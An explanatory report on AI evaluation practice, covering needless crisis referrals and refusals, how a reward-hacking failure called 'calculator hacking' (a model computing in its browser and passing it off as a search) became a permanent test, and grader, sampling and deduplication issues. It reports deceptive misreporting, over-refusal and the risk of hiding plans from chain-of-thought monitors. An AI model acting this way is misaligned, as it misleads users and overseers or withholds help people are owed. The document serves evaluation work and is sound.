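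Simulations are also short. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tried conversations of 10 to 30 turns, found that most had settled by about turn 15, and used 20 turns for its main tests. Conversations with real people could still change after that, though 20 turns may be a sensible place to stop a simulation. Peart and colleagues point out that real conversations can run to thousands of turns over several weeks.

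Experts may not agree on where a conversation went wrong, even when the conversation is realistic. In *DistressBench* (2026), agreement between clinicians had a kappa of 0.64 for labels on the final reply but only about 0.03 for labels on individual turns, which is almost no better than chance. The researchers withdrew their measurement of how models deteriorate from turn to turn. Models scored lower on the benchmark's multi-turn tasks than on its single-turn tasks (0.685 against 0.742), but this may be because the multi-turn tasks were harder.

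### The cost of needless refusals and referrals

The case for testing crisis conversations heavily is that a bad reply can do severe harm. If a bad reply to someone with suicidal thoughts does 10,000 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, and the model fails equally often on both, these conversations account for 0.05 per cent of messages but about five times as much expected harm as all the others. A test suite that matched traffic would devote 1 test in 2,000 to them.

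But a test suite that contains only crises can reward a model for treating every user as if they were in crisis. OpenAI's automated safety tests check whether a reply contains disallowed content, so a model could score well by refusing to discuss anything painful. In Peart and colleagues' study, a reply also met the standard if it was stronger than the support workers expected, so a model that stopped every task to discuss the user's safety would have scored 100 per cent. The study's conversations with no signs of distress could have revealed this problem, but the main results compare only conversations in which the user showed such signs.

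A change to the model can easily cause more needless referrals than improved replies. Of 100,000 messages, about 50 show signs of suicidal thoughts. Suppose a change corrects 10 bad replies to those 50 messages but adds an unnecessary hotline number to 1 per cent of the other replies. It produces about 100 needless referrals for each reply it corrects. That may be acceptable if the referrals only irritate people, but someone who mentions a bad week and gets a standard crisis message may say less next time. Peart and colleagues cite research in which women who had experienced domestic abuse described withdrawing from further help after their doctors responded dismissively or judgementally.

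To check for this, OpenAI tested ordinary chats with and without safety summaries when it introduced them, and found no meaningful difference in which replies users preferred. This suggests that overall quality held up, but GPT-4o's flattery also did well on user preference, and an average over all chats could hide a problem among people who mention mild sadness. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI claims that the model handles unsafe requests better and refuses harmless ones less often.

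OpenAI worked with more than 80 licensed experts to build MentalHealthBench, which it released in September 2026. It created the benchmark partly because most earlier evaluations had concentrated on emergencies, and the benchmark also covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and supporting someone else. A team could go further by writing pairs of conversations that differ in only one important detail. For example, a user who has slept badly for a week might have a new baby in one conversation and have begun giving away their belongings in the other. A model that suggests a crisis line in both would pass a test that included only conversations like the second, but comparing its two responses would show that it had failed to distinguish between the situations.

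## How a newly found failure becomes a permanent test

Developers test how models handle conversations about suicide because the danger is obvious in advance. They had no such reason to check for calculator hacking, in which a model does sums in its web browser and presents this as a search. GPT-5.1 began doing this in November 2025. Within four months OpenAI had a definition and a grader for it, but its forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would do it was far too low.

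### How calculator hacking escaped OpenAI's tests

Williams and colleagues classify calculator hacking as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. It is easy to miss because the sum may be right, in which case a grader that checks only the answer will pass the reply and the user has little reason to complain.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), released with GPT-5.2 a month after GPT-5.1, describes several tests for deception. One uses requests like those that led earlier models to deceive users. Another removes the images from questions about charts and checks whether the model answers anyway. Others give the model impossible coding tasks or a browser that returns only errors. The broken browser can reveal whether a model invents search results, but not whether it would misuse a working browser as a calculator.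 The requests based on earlier models' deception were also unlikely to reveal a fault those models didn't have.

OpenAI's researchers described the behaviour in December 2025 and later found that an audit of replayed conversations would have revealed it before release. OpenAI sometimes writes in its summary of that work as if the audit had caught the behaviour in time, but the check was retrospective. The older conversations did not need to contain the fault. A user might have asked the old model for a calculation and received a normal answer, and GPT-5.1's reply to the same message would then show the problem.

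According to OpenAI, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the releases it studied. This implies a rate above 322 per 100,000 replies, which was the rate of fabricated facts in GPT-5.4. Calculator hacking fell to 11 per 100,000 in GPT-5.2.

By March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* listed calculator hacking as a separate category of deceptive behaviour, "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". A separate category is useful because a total can hide large changes in a rare fault. OpenAI had put GPT-5.2's overall deception rate at 1.6 per cent. If calculator hacking tripled and nothing else changed, that rate would rise only to about 1.62 per cent.

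The rate tripled to 35.2 per 100,000 with GPT-5.4, although OpenAI had concluded in the system card that very significant increases in misaligned behaviour were unlikely. The replay forecast of 1.7 was wrong even with a fixed grader, and the error probably came from the replay software.

### The upkeep cycle

A team can turn a newly found failure into a lasting test in nine steps:

1. Detect a suspicious reply through monitoring, complaints or reading conversations.
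2. Confirm that the model is at fault, rather than the test or the surrounding software.
3. Define the fault precisely enough that two people would label the same replies.
4. Write a grader that applies the definition.
5. Check the grader against human labels.
6. Add cases that could provoke the fault, and similar ones where the behaviour would be acceptable.
7. Fix the model or the product.
8. Retest on the new cases, on cases the engineers did not use for the fix, and on the rest of the suite.
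9. Keep measuring the fault in real traffic.

Confirming the fault can save a team from fixing the wrong thing. GPT-5.2 at first seemed to invent answers about missing images more often than earlier models. OpenAI then found that this was partly because some prompts demanded a strict format, such as a single integer, which left no room to report that the image was missing. Training the model to score better on those prompts could have taught it to ignore reasonable formatting instructions.

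Graders can also mark correct answers as failures. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, describes a benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 per cent. A researcher found that the grader rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…, and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After corrections, and with less restrictive software around the model, it scored 95 per cent.

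### Writing and checking the grader

Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. The GPT-5.4 card's category name for calculator hacking includes a motive, avoiding citations, which is harder to judge than whether the model pretended to search. A workable definition also has to settle borderline cases in which the model doesn't pretend that a calculation was a search. For example, it might search for an exchange rate and then use the browser to multiply by it, or say openly that it calculated the answer.

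Anthropic recommends grading with ordinary code wherever possible and with a model otherwise. For calculator hacking, code could check the tool log for arithmetic, and a model could judge whether the reply implied that a search had taken place. Anthropic also suggests using a separate model grader for each question and letting each grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks evidence.

A grader that looked only at the final number would pass every correct answer that the model reached by calculator hacking. Anthropic's guide also recommends that graders often judge what an agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents find valid methods that test writers did not foresee. This makes sense for measuring ability, but it fits this fault less well.

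People can check the grader by reading only a small share of the replies. At GPT-5.4's rate, a sample of 700,000 replies would contain about 250 flagged for calculator hacking, few enough for people to read them all. This would show how many of the flags were right, but not how many cases the grader missed. To find those, reviewers could read a sample of the unflagged replies whose tool logs contain arithmetic, which would turn up far more missed cases than reading unflagged replies at random.

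Human review can also show that a test needs repair. OpenAI tests how well a monitor can spot problems by reading a model's reasoning. In two groups of these tests, GPT-5.4 appeared harder to monitor than GPT-5. Staff read the disputed cases from one group, called Memory, and found many in which the model's reasoning used a hint and the monitor correctly flagged it. But a separate grader, which looked only at the final answer, found no effect from the hint, so the test counted the monitor's flag as a mistake.

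OpenAI decided to leave Memory and the other affected test, Anti-Scheming, out of future system cards until it had fixed the grading. This avoids publishing misleading scores but leaves a coverage gap until the replacements are ready. OpenAI could not rule out that part of the drop was real.

### How many cases a new test needs

Anthropic says that 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures are a good start, since early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. Teams often put off building tests because they think they need hundreds of cases. Anthropic also recommends testing both when a behaviour should occur and when it shouldn't. Its tests for web search in Claude.ai included questions that needed a search, such as the weather, and questions the model could answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. A test for calculator hacking also needs both kinds of case, because a model that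 never opened its browser would otherwise get a perfect score.

Fifty cases may be too few to detect a rare fault. Suppose that only 1 per cent of requests could provoke calculator hacking. GPT-5.4's overall rate of 35.2 per 100,000 would then mean a failure rate of about 3.5 per cent on those requests. A team that ran 50 such cases once each would have a 17 per cent chance of seeing no failures. Running each case four times would reduce that chance to less than 0.1 per cent if the 200 runs were independent. Repeated runs of one case are usually less informative than runs of different cases, so the real chance of seeing no failures would be higher.

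The same test is much less useful for showing that a fix worked. If 200 independent runs produce no failures, the 3/n rule puts the failure rate on these requests below 1.5 per cent, or 15 per 100,000 of all replies. That limit is higher than GPT-5.2's actual rate of 11 per 100,000. Confirming a rate as low as the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 would take about 1,800 runs without a failure. A small permanent test can detect the fault if it becomes common again, but measuring a low rate still requires real traffic or a faithful replay of it.

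The test environment also has to match the product. Anthropic advises starting each run from a clean copy, because leftover files can help or hinder the model. In some of Anthropic's own tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the saved history of earlier attempts. For calculator hacking, the team would also need to give the model the same browser tool and instructions it has in users' conversations, because adding more cases can't correct for a tool that works differently in the test.

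### Who decides what to test first

After trying several ways of dividing the work, Anthropic found it most effective to have a dedicated team maintain the shared testing software while product teams and subject experts wrote most of the tests and ran them. Its guide also encourages product managers, customer-success staff and salespeople to contribute tests, because they know what users need. The guide recommends drawing the first tests from the bug tracker and support queue, giving priority to the failures that affect users most.

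User impact depends on both frequency and severity, and a team also has to consider cost. One simple way to combine them is to calculate

frequency × severity × share of failures the test would help prevent / cost.

For GPT-5.4, calculator hacking occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 replies, and unsafe help with self-harm 3.7 times. Suppose that a self-harm failure is 1,000 times as serious, that its test costs ten times as much because clinicians must write it, and that each test would help prevent the same share of failures. The self-harm test is then about ten times as valuable for its cost. The calculator test would come first if a self-harm failure were less than about 95 times as serious.

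These severity figures are invented, and a product team, a clinician and an engineer might each choose different ones. It is better for them to argue openly about the ratio than to set it by the number of complaints. Anthropic warns that user reports are sparse and self-selected. Calculator hacking may prompt almost no reports.

The calculation also depends on which tests the suite already has. A developer with thousands of self-harm tests may learn little from another 50. A fault that does little harm by itself can still deserve attention if it reveals a problem in training. A model that has learned to fake a search may also have learned to fake other work, though the calculator cases alone can't show whether it has.

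### When a user's conversation becomes a test

The most realistic test case is the conversation in which the fault occurred, but using it raises privacy concerns even when the user has agreed to let the developer use their data. A permanent test may keep the conversation in use for years, and more staff may read it than would read one reply in a large sample.

A user may also later withdraw permission to use a conversation. Removing the account details protects the user but makes the conversation harder to find if this happens. A team could keep a separate, restricted record linking tests to accounts, though that record would itself be sensitive. Setting an expiry date for each conversation avoids the need for such a record, but the team then has to replace cases regularly.

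Another option is to write new cases with the same structure, as DevBench did with code completions. The developer should then run the new cases on the old model to check that they still provoke the fault. Suppose GPT-5.1 fails on 30 per cent of the original conversations but only 2 per cent of the rewritten ones. The rewriting has probably removed whatever triggered the fault, so a good score from the next model would be weak evidence that the fault is fixed. The developer can run this check only if it has kept the old model and a working copy of its tools.

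### Fixes that work only on the test cases

Engineers can fix every known case of a failure without fixing its cause. If all the calculator tests involve percentages, training might stop the model from misusing its browser to calculate percentages but not to convert currencies or work out dates. The model would then pass the tests, but users would still encounter the failure.

Drawing test cases from the data used to train a model can affect its published score. OpenAI did this in its tests for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. GPT-5.2 got nearly perfect scores, but OpenAI says these tests can't show how well a model resists new kinds of attack.

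Holding back a random fifth of the cases is a weak safeguard if they closely resemble the rest. Holding back a whole kind of case is a better check. For instance, engineers could work on percentages and unit conversions while testers held back dates and currencies. After several rounds of fixes, even the held-back cases lose some of their value, because the engineers have seen the scores and kept the changes that raised them. The team then needs new cases from recent traffic.

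A fix can also make a fault harder to see. OpenAI's grader checks the model's chain of thought for calculator hacking, so a model that stopped mentioning its plan there might get a better score while still misleading users. Comparing the tool log with the reply would be a useful second check because it doesn't depend on the chain of thought.

There is some evidence that tests built from real failures help beyond the cases they came from. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that improving a long-running model's results on tests derived from incidents had led to safer behaviour in use. The company had also changed its monitoring and other safeguards after those incidents, so the tests may not explain all of the improvement.

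### Tests that every model passes

A successful test eventually stops distinguishing between models. Anthropic recommends moving such tests into a regression suite, which a team reruns to check that old abilities and fixes still work. These tests should pass nearly every time, so a falling score is a sign that something has broken. Harder tests then replace them for measuring progress. In its training material, Anthropic also advises developers to keep adding cases from monitoring as old ones become less useful for telling models apart.

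For GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed jailbreak examples on which all its models, including GPT-4o, had been consistently safe. For GPT-5.4, it replaced the jailbreak test with one based on the work of people who try to break the model's safeguards, in which an attacker adapts over several turns.

Removing easy examples makes scores harder to compare. If a model fails 20 of 1,000 examples, it scores 98 per cent. If the team then removes 900 that every model passes, the same model scores 80 per cent on the remaining 100. The team would also miss any later failures among the 900. Running those 900 less often, instead of removing them, would save most of the cost and still catch a large regression.

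A test can also get a perfect score while the fault it targets is growing, as happened with OpenAI's difficult prompts on extremism. Before moving a test to the regression suite, a team should check the latest traffic for the fault. If it still occurs there, the test needs harder or more varied cases.

### Removing duplicates

Each incident adds tests, and a much-discussed fault can dominate the overall failure rate. Suppose a model fails 20 of 1,000 tests, or 2 per cent. The team adds 200 calculator tests, of which the model fails 20, and the overall failure rate rises to 3.3 per cent. After a fix, the model passes all 200 and the rate falls to 1.7 per cent. The model now appears better than at the start, although its results on the original 1,000 tests are the same.

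Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent and Distinctive*, tried to reduce this kind of imbalance by removing similar prompts. Their method converts prompts into embeddings, links pairs that are too similar, and looks for the largest set in which no two prompts are linked. If prompt B resembles both A and C, but A and C don't resemble each other, the method keeps A and C and drops B.

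They applied it to four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, using existing scores for 66 models. They tried 2,563 combinations of embedding model, similarity measure, cut-off and search algorithm. They report that the less severe cut-offs removed 25 to 48 per cent of prompts on average. In their detailed results, one of these cut-offs removed 37 to 45 per cent, and the rank correlation with the full benchmark averaged 0.992. A milder one removed 25 to 33 per cent, and the correlation averaged 0.996.

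Rankings changed more under heavier cuts. The correlation fell below 0.95 in 409 combinations, about 16 per cent of the total. Of these, 85 per cent came from the two harshest cut-offs, which removed roughly 80 to 93 per cent of prompts. Only about six came from the cut-off that removed 37 to 45 per cent. IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, accounted for 65 per cent of the cases, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, for another 28 per cent.

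Kjorvezir and colleagues argue that a changed ranking may be an improvement, because the full benchmark gives too much weight to some subjects. They may be right, but the change alone doesn't show which ranking is better. Prompts spread evenly over all subjects don't match real use either.

The description of the method also contains a contradiction. It has the program linking prompts whose distance is *above* the cut-off, which, taken literally, would keep prompts that are close together and discard the variety. The program may have used similarity scores instead, which would give the intended result. But one of the three measures is a form of Euclidean distance, where a larger number means less similar, and rankings were largely stable with all three. The main results also don't compare the method with removing the same number of prompts at random, which might have preserved the rankings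 just as well. The study is therefore good evidence that these benchmarks can lose a third of their prompts with little effect on rankings, but weak evidence that removing duplicates is the reason.

A stable ranking is also not enough for a safety suite. Only five prompts in 1,000 might reveal a rare fault, and deleting them would barely change the ranking of 66 models. Two prompts can look almost identical but need different replies, like the paired conversations about poor sleep. A program that kept only one of them would remove the contrast.

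Weighting is safer than deletion when a team can run all the cases. If the 200 calculator cases together count as much as ten ordinary tests, the team can still use them to detect a regression without letting them dominate the total. In the example above, the total would be about 2.1 per cent before the fix and 2.0 per cent after it.
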